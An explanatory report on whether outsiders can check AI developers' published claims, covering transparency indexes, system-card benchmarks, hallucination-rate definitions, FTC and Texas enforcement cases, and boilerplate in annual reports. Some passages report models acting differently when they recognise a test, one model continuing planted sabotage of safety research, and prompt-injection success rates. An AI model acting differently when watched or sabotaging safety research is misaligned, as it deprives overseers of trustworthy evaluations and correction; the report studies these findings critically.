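Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation for the left-hand column of numbers. Good capability scores help sell a model, while published risk results might be used in a lawsuit. That would not explain why so few companies let others repeat the capability tests.

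The standard is a rough guide to checkability. If a benchmark is public, outsiders can write their own code and check the result at least approximately without the company's help. But published code is of little use once a company has withdrawn the version of the model it tested.

The fourth indicator concerns the overlap between training data and test data. A model that has already seen a benchmark's questions and answers may recall them, in which case its score exaggerates how well it would do on new questions. To earn the point, a company must measure this overlap and disclose it, and none of the 13 did so adequately. Outsiders usually cannot measure it because they cannot see the training data. Even if they reproduce a published score, they cannot tell how much of it came from memory.

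### What a point is worth

Scorers read official company communications and decide whether each statement meets the criterion. The method doesn't include checking whether the statements are true, so a company can earn the same point for a statement that anyone could test, one that only an auditor could test, or one that is false.

IBM estimated that it had spent $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on processing data. Only one other company, Writer, disclosed its costs. IBM's figures are specific enough for an auditor with the company's accounts to check, but the public can't check them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such costs very difficult to estimate.

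Under a rule introduced in 2025, a company can earn points for information it doesn't supply if it says that it doesn't have the information and names the party that does. Writer scored 100% for usage data, although no company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. This rule probably explains the score, because Writer, like IBM, had said that it lacked information from the businesses that deploy its models. The rule is fair to companies that don't have the information, but a reader who sees full marks for usage data would expect the company to have published some.

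A scorer who is checking whether a document covers a topic can also miss details. Wan and colleagues quote IBM's risk results, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information (higher is better). The quoted passage labels these as results for Granite 3.0, but the model in the index was Granite 3.3. IBM may have given figures for the newer version elsewhere in its report. Anyone checking the claim would need to know which version it was about.

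A low score can also understate how much outsiders can check. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below 35, but they had released their models for anyone to download. With suitable hardware, outsiders can run those exact versions for as long as they like and test the companies' performance claims. Writer scored 72 but did not let outsiders download its model. Releasing a model earns one point out of 100, even though it does more than most other disclosures to make measured results checkable. Researchers have to go through a company's claims one at a time to find out how many are checkable, as was done in the studies in the next section.

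### The case for scoring completeness

An auditor can only check claims that a company has made. If a developer publishes nothing about its training data, for example, the auditor has no figure to compare with the records. Completeness is therefore a necessary first step, and a low score on a sensible list of disclosure items shows where to press the company for answers.

A public list of questions also shows which topics a company has left out, which a reader of a 200-page system card could easily miss. In the Stanford index, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information is proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes added a specific reason that readers can dispute, such as the risk that competitors could work out its methods from its computing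 figures.

The scoring has also led companies to disclose new information. In 2024, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, they clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures after seeing their first scores, and gained an average of 9.71 points. Some of this improvement was in presentation. Wan and colleagues had given companies model answers for the first time, and IBM copied the format of those answers almost throughout. IBM and Google both have partnerships with the Stanford centre that houses the index, though the team states that these ties did not affect the scoring.

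Changes in what companies disclosed about security were more substantive. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models against theft, and found that 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

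## How many published claims an outsider can check

Two audits from 2026 counted claims instead of topics. The smaller one, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It assessed whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the company had released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on six fields related to reproducibility and found that only 21% were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the context in which the company ran it.

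Cards from the largest developers contain examples of all three. A precise number can still be ambiguous. In the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording and missing results make it unclear how common this awareness is. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other test results.

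According to *Silent Updates* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models, without saying which versions produced the scores. Software developers can connect to dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake or tested something else. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's misbehaviour figures for GPT-6 Astra, because the figures rest on internal tasks that outsiders can't access.

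The larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models. Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes AI principles.

| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
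|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

### Why 21% and 38% are not rival estimates

Chaudhury's test is stricter. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 71% on a public benchmark, and gives the number of questions and two other models' scores. A reader could fairly call that claim well supported, but nobody could verify the score from the release alone if the developer left out its prompts and settings.

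An unsubstantiated claim can still be checkable. If a Hugging Face card says, without giving figures, that a model beats LLaMA 2 on a named benchmark, anyone can download both models and test the claim. Mahule's 20.1% is therefore not the share of claims that are uncheckable.

The two audits also cover different documents. Chaudhury's audit covers the disclosures of leading AI labs, whereas academics and hobbyists write many Hugging Face cards. HELM reports are not company claims, since Stanford runs the tests on other organisations' models. Testing by a university team probably raises the share of well-supported claims, so the share for company documents alone is probably lower than 38.1%. Adding the two audits' counts would give about 36%, but that number would not describe any real group of documents.

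Both percentages are also uncertain. Chaudhury's 21% is about 13 claims out of 61. If those 61 were a random sample from a much larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be roughly 13% to 33%. Mahule's interval for well-supported claims is 33.5% to 42.8%, calculated by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the collected claims and measuring how much the result varies.

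The true uncertainty is probably larger. Mahule's interval is about as wide as one would expect from 412 unrelated claims, but the claims came from only 92 documents, about four or five each, and a developer who leaves the prompts out of one claim probably leaves them out of others. Chaudhury's claims are also grouped, at about four per document. Neither interval accounts for how the researchers chose the documents, and Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept.

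The count also depends on what the researcher treats as a claim. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims that a compressed model, a version that needs less memory, performs as well as the original. On six cards from one publisher, all with the same underlying evidence, the claim appeared as a sentence on three, as two scores side by side on two, and as a single table cell on one. A researcher who collected only sentences would miss half of them. For this reason, the audit reports its count of 17 as a minimum. No second person checked the coding. Chaudhury and Mahule are each the only named author of their audits, so one person may have decided the doubtful cases there too.

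Results also depend on whether the checker must repeat the company's test or may write a new one. Moshood and colleagues, who allowed new prompts, could test just over half of the safety claims they examined. Often, an outsider can find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests but can't confirm the company's reported refusal rate.

Still, both audits found that most claims fell short of the standard they used, and the upper end of each interval is below 50%.

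### Why safety claims do worst

Safety claims are harder to grade than most claims about ability. A program can check a maths answer against an answer key, but grading a safety test requires judging whether the model did the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the right dose of a drug, where the request is innocent but a bad answer could hurt someone. Outsiders need the grading instructions to know what the developer counted as a good answer. Anthropic acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

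Developers also have better reasons for secrecy about safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold a list of prompts that get a model to help with weapons, but not to leave out the number of prompts, the model version or the margin of error, none of which would help an attacker much.

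### One system card, read closely

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined a single document in more depth. Simula summarises the study in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A team led by Michael Riegler compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team assessed the documents and did not test the models.

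It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on large computing budgets or on settings that the public cannot use. Anthropic gives enough detail in the card to see the obstacle in particular cases:

| Test | Mythos 5's score | Why the public cannot repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks, finding paths through very long inputs | 79.4% | The problems are longer than the public interface accepts |
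| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 59.0% | Some answers take longer than the interface's one-hour limit |
| RiemannBench, research mathematics | 55.0% | Surge AI, which wrote the 25 problems, keeps them private |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding programs | 84–93% | Filters block the task on Fable 5, and only vetted partners can use Mythos 5 |

Anthropic says outsiders can't reproduce the first two results through the public interface. It also published a result from Surge AI that it could not reproduce. Surge AI ran GDP.pdf, its own benchmark of questions about business documents, and found that Fable 5 fully met the grading criteria on 29.8% of the questions. Anthropic's own runs scored lower, though it considered them a fair guide to the differences between Claude models.

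Other scores in the card came from outside testers. Cursor, which sells coding software, ran its own benchmark on Fable 5, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a physics benchmark on Mythos 5.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a further problem for independent testers of Fable 5. Anthropic's filters refused some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5. The higher Vals AI score is close to that figure but doesn't confirm it, because many of the answers came from Opus 4.8.

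The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days. Then, after a US government export-control directive, Anthropic shut down both models for all users worldwide. The models were still unavailable when Simula published its summary, so customers could not repeat any of the tests at that point.

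### Regressions under reassuring headlines

Riegler's team also accused Anthropic of quietly reporting several regressions (areas where the new model did worse than older ones) under a reassuring headline. The card's figures support this to different degrees in the three areas Simula names.

The charge is strongest for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Anthropic introduced this part of the card by calling the Mythos models "our most resilient models against prompt injection to date". It then gave these success rates for attackers, where lower is better:

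| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark, 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, without safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Using a computer, without safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Using a web browser, with existing safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Mythos 5 beat its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on only one of the four tests. Anthropic also called Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, its most robust generally available model. Yet in the browser test, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against that underlying model as against Opus 4.8, which was already on general release. Anthropic had built new safeguards that stopped every attack in that test, but it was still planning to introduce them when it published the card. None of this is in the headline, although the browser results appear only six pages later.

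The evidence is more mixed on sabotage of safety research. According to Simula, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely to compromise such research than older versions. The institute gave each model a planted record of work in which it had already begun the sabotage, then measured how often it continued. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2% and two Opus models 1%. Without that record, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. Simula's summary doesn't mention the planted record, which makes the finding sound worse than it was.

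Anthropic's presentation made the finding easy to miss. It printed the institute's conclusions in the body of the card, including the judgement that the increase was "noteworthy". But it said only that the model would "more readily" continue misconduct of this kind in its list of key findings, and it left the result out of the executive summary. Anthropic's launch announcement described misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That description may well be accurate, since it was about a broader automated test, but it did not tell customers about the institute's result.

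The charge is weakest for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mentioned "some regressions" in this area in its executive summary. In long test conversations, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Mythos Preview 70%, with margins of error of 14 and 13 points, so chance could explain the difference. Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5, the newer model, slightly weaker overall. Fable 5 scored 96% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. Businesses that build on the model directly do not get those instructions and would have to write their own.

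### A hidden safeguard

Simula also objected that Anthropic had added a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without telling the user. In the first version of the card, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". An outsider who got a poor result on such a task could not have known whether the model or the safeguard caused it.

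Anthropic revised the card two days after release. Anthropic's apps now pass these requests to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The limit that Simula criticised was therefore gone by 11 June, but readers know about it only because Anthropic had described it.

### How Anthropic compares, and its response

Simula found obstacles to reproduction in the OpenAI and Google cards similar to those in Anthropic's, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than either company on how its models compare with competitors' and on contamination, the overlap between training and test data. Doing better than other companies on contamination doesn't take much, since no company in the Stanford index earned the point for disclosing it. Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination. For its main coding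 benchmark, for example, Anthropic only referred readers to an earlier card for its check on memorised answers.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the analysis. In October it took the general position that outside evaluators with deep access can examine what it cannot publish. Its next cards put some unfavorable results near the front. In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic wrote that the model had regressed in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and that as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

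## Accuracy figures and benchmark scores

A percentage looks like the easiest kind of claim to check. But a figure such as "87% accurate" summarises an experiment, and nobody can repeat the experiment from the summary alone. An outsider also needs to know:

- the test set, including any questions the company left out
- the denominator, which is the total the company divided by
- the test setup, meaning everything besides the model that affects the score, such as prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading
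- the exact version of the model
- the margin of error

tairc, in *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, offers a simple way to decide whether a detail is worth reporting. Imagine removing it, and ask whether a reasonable reader could then reach a different conclusion about the system. Few published scores would do well on this test. tairc cites a June 2026 preprint covering more than 101,000 reported results, in which 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

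The margin of error matters most when scores are close. The science benchmark GPQA has 448 questions. If a model gets 90% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about three points either way, so a rival that scores 88% may be just as good. A company can run the test several times to average out variation in the model's answers, but it needs more questions to find out whether the model was lucky in which ones it was asked.

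### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. The benchmark also measures how many actions the model needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize Foundation figures that Mowshowitz quoted in a review of the model.

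The foundation had found a similar gap two months earlier for GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

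| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even "62.7% on the standard setup" is incomplete, because the score on that setup ranges over 45 points depending on the reasoning effort level. Oddly, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. In the adapted setup, effort made hardly any difference.

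ARC Prize ran the tests itself, so both scores are verified claims. The standard setup compares models from different companies using the same minimal software. The adapted setup measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which may be closer to what a customer gets.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That sentence omits the test setup, so a reader could easily compare the score with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got with the standard setup. Much of the difference might come from the software used in the setup.

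OpenAI reasonably objected to the 7.8% score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It now plans to publish both scores with clear labels, which addresses both concerns.

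The public can't repeat either test exactly, because the foundation doesn't publish the scored games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that withholding tasks in the earlier ARC tests reduces the risk that models have already seen them in training, which outsiders can rarely rule out. Outsiders can run ARC Prize's open-source testing software on the public games, but they have to trust the foundation for the headline numbers.

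### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" from the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer. A company selling an AI product might instead divide its errors by all the outputs it tested. Suppose two invented models answer the same 1,000 questions:

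| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 150 |
| Declined to answer | 80 | 350 |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 120 of 920 (13%) | 150 of 650 (23%) |

Model A's hallucination rate is twice Model B's by the first method but lower by the other two. All six percentages are correct. The first method measures how a model behaves when it can't answer correctly, and the second measures how often a user who asks these questions will get a false answer.

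Each method can mislead on its own. A model that answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other would have a rate of 100% by the first method. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero by the second.

A company can also lower the figure by counting only serious errors. If two of Model A's 120 wrong answers were dangerous, its maker could truthfully advertise a "severe hallucination rate" of 0.2%. If each answer had ten sentences and the company counted sentences instead of answers, the rate would fall to 0.02%.

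### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

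The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. Paxton's office said the company's accuracy claims were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately, using an independently developed system for classifying errors by severity. It also said the industry had no common system for classifying errors in this kind of summary.

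The settlement doesn't establish who was right about the error rate. To judge the rate, a hospital would need to know what Pieces counted as one output and as a severe error. If each sentence counted as an output, and a typical note had 50 sentences, "1 per 100,000" would mean one severe error in every 2,000 notes.

Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Someone with medical training would probably have to do much of that checking.

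Texas did not fine Pieces, but mainly demanded the missing details. Under the terms quoted in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), if Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose the metric's meaning and "the method, procedure, or any other process" it used to calculate it. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. This makes sense when the evidence consists of patients' records.

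Pieces must also tell customers what types of data or models it used in training and describe its products' known limits. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, reports that the duties run through 2029, with periodic state monitoring. Pieces says Texas can end the agreement, on request, after the first year.

### Workado and the 98% detector

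Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Until about June 2024, it advertised that the tool could tell human writing from the output of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots with 98.3% accuracy.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, traced the number in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Workado had not built the model behind its tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it on Hugging Face. They had also published their test results:

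| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text that the model caught | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first figure to people who mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, but it never tested the tool on that kind of text. It also falsely said the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Anyone who knew which model Workado was using could have found the problem on a public web page.

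The FTC then made its own mistake with denominators. In its April 2025 press release, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and the head of its consumer-protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% figure covers only the texts written by AI, and the figure for all the texts was 74.5%.

If the students' test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures come from the same run, their model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but seldom labelled human writing as AI, whereas a coin toss would also have mislabelled half of the human texts. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, but this difference would matter to a student accused of cheating.

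The FTC relied on the students' results and didn't report any tests of its own. It didn't need to establish how accurate the tool was on marketing copy, because it can treat a performance claim as deceptive if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

The Commission approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order did not include a fine, but each breach of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

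### Enforcement since then

The FTC has since dropped some kinds of AI case and continued with others. In July 2025 the Trump administration told it to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. In December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, reasoning that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool unlawful. DiResta (2026) finds in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency still acts when companies make false statements about what their AI products can do.

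In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an advertising service that supposedly picked up consumers' conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists.

Lawyers disagree about how many such cases there are. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says the FTC began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025. In February 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted only three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025. The counts cover different periods and may also use different definitions of an AI case, since many of these schemes involved promises about income.

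The agency may soon pay more attention to error rates. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to produce inaccurate outputs. Comments closed at the end of that month, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

None of the cases DiResta describes involves a benchmark score from a leading developer. The rules would in principle apply to such a score, and Fleischaker notes that they cover claims made to business customers as well as consumers. In practice, the FTC has acted against cruder claims, and a developer that reports a real score without describing the test setup has so far faced little risk of FTC action.

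### From a narrow test to a broad claim

The students' 98.3% was a real result, but Workado wrongly applied it to a different kind of text. Leading developers sometimes make a similar inference when they treat a score on one benchmark as evidence of a general ability such as "reasoning". *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, sets out a method for judging whether such an inference is justified.

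The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, an abstract quality such as intelligence that nobody can measure directly. The second step is to state the claim exactly, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

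Salaudeen and colleagues apply the method to three claims that a high GPQA score might support. The score mostly supports the narrowest claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. PhD-level experts get only about 65% of the questions right, so the questions are hard. A broader claim, that the model can answer specialist questions across the sciences, would need more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in subjects like medicine and engineering.

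The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, and here the brief finds GPQA largely inadequate. The method uses five kinds of validity, each of which asks for something different from the test:

| Kind of validity | What it asks | The gap between GPQA and general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It leaves out many types of reasoning |
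| Criterion | Do the results agree with an accepted measure? | Someone would have to compare them with other established tests of reasoning |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality it is meant to measure? | Multiple-choice questions may miss deeper analysis |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | They may not carry over to logic puzzles or philosophy |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Readers may assume the model has expertise it lacks |

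The ratings are subjective, as stated in the brief, and two careful readers could disagree about how much evidence is enough. A poor rating doesn't make the broad claim false, because the method only tests whether the evidence offered for a claim supports it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is much better evidence of reasoning than any multiple-choice score.

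ARC-AGI-3 shows the same problem on a larger scale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of AGI (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. This objection would apply even if the model had scored 99.9% on the standard setup, because it concerns what the games can measure.

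Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are good evidence for those claims, before anyone uses an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare. Workado would have struggled to do this, because its only evidence came from research abstracts.

### When the public model refuses the test

Outsiders sometimes can't repeat a test that a developer has described well, because the version of the model they can use won't answer the questions. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters that screen for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models.

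The safety case for such filters is that some answers on these subjects could help someone break into a computer system or make a weapon. A defender and an attacker may ask the same question, and a filter often can't distinguish them. A strict filter will therefore also block some harmless questions, including some from benchmarks.

Independent testers had to decide how to score the questions that Fable 5 did not answer itself. Artificial Analysis counted answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that stood in for it, towards Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 stood in on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the choice barely affected Fable 5's overall result on Vals AI's index, which was 75.14% with help from Opus 4.8 and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, however, Fable 5 ranked second with that help and 94th without it,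 which shows that an average over many subjects can hide the few in which the model is almost unusable.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which were then diverted. Of the tasks it completed itself, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. These figures show both how capable Fable 5 is and how much its filters affect users.

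Testers could also have credited Fable 5 with another model's work by accident. When Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so anyone who saved only the answers would have missed it.

Testing the model without filters would help people who want to know how dangerous it is, but the score would apply to a version that ordinary customers can't use. With filters, the score may change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. A useful score for a filtered model is therefore reported with the date of the test, the share of questions refused and how the tester scored refusals.

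Besides the filters, Anthropic's data-retention rule was an obstacle, and ARC Prize had declined to test Fable 5 because of it. When OpenAI announced its 99.9% score in September 2026, Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, noted that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 score to compare it with.

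## Boilerplate in statements by companies that use AI

Most published test scores come from developers, while companies that use AI usually describe it in prose. These descriptions appear in annual reports, on web pages about responsible AI, and in forms for customers. Some of this prose is boilerplate, meaning wording general enough to fit many companies or systems unchanged.

A simple way to spot boilerplate is to change the company's name and ask what becomes false. Suppose an invented bank writes:

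> Brightwater Bank is committed to using AI responsibly. AI is developing rapidly and may create risks that could affect our business.

Put "Halden Foods" in place of "Brightwater Bank" and nothing becomes false. Now suppose the bank had written:

> Since March 2026, Brightwater Bank has used software from Tallis to sort customer complaints by urgency. In June, our staff checked 500 of the software's decisions and found 31 wrong.

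The second statement would almost certainly be false of Halden Foods. Even if Halden bought the same software, it is unlikely to have started using it in the same month and found the same number of errors. The statement is therefore specific, although customers still couldn't check the 31 errors without the bank's records.

The name-swap test can mistake a checkable claim for boilerplate. "We do not use AI to screen job applicants" often stays true when another company's name is swapped in, because it is true of many companies. But it is false of any company that does, and a former recruiter could expose it. A better test is whether any company would be lying if it made the statement.

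Researchers who study thousands of documents need measures that software can apply. Each of the usual ones can go wrong:

| Measure | Result for the bank's two statements | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other companies' texts | High for the first, low for the second | Customers of one supplier may truthfully write the same thing |
| Repetition from year to year | The first could run every year, while the second would need new figures | A fact that hasn't changed needs no new wording |
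| Names, numbers and dates | None in the first except the bank's name; a supplier, two dates and two counts in the second | Trivial facts count as much as important ones |
| Hedging words | "May" and "could" in the first, none in the second | Some risks really are uncertain |

Greaves (2025), in *S&P 500’s Automation Anxieties*, compared annual reports from year to year to find new AI warnings from companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Companies can learn to write for software that analyzes their reports, for example by adding a few dates. Several recent studies instead have a language model rate each passage against a written definition.

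### AI in annual reports

Listed companies in the US must describe the main risks to their business in a section of the annual report called "Risk Factors". The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Smaller companies are also disclosing it more often. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 US annual reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and found that 4% of companies mentioned AI in their risk sections for 2020 and 43% for 2024.

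Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found boilerplate from both large technology companies and ordinary firms. Meta, for example, wrote that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which any company with products could write. They did not count how much of the text was boilerplate, and they list this as a limitation.

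Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did count it, in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. A language model rated each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, and each report took the rating that most of its passages had. These are the results for the 2025 reports that mentioned AI as a risk, with Jaworski and Sutton's examples:

| Rating | Example | Share of reports |
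|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | 11% |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
| Substantive | A company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date | 10.4% |

Of all 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk and 4.3% did so substantively. The method may slightly understate the 4.3% figure, because a report with one detailed warning and several vague ones counts as moderate.

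Boilerplate looks rare at 11%, but that figure depends on how one defines it. The example of a moderate statement would also fit another company if the name were changed, and no possible finding would contradict it. Many of the moderate reports probably contain little that anyone could check. Even the substantive example is checkable only by someone with access to the company's accounts.

Companies were more concrete about how they use AI than about its risks. Of the reports that described the company's own use, 33.8% did so substantively. Jaworski and Sutton found only five passages, in four reports, that described harm AI had already caused. They think companies report incidents elsewhere, so the count is weak evidence of how often incidents happen.

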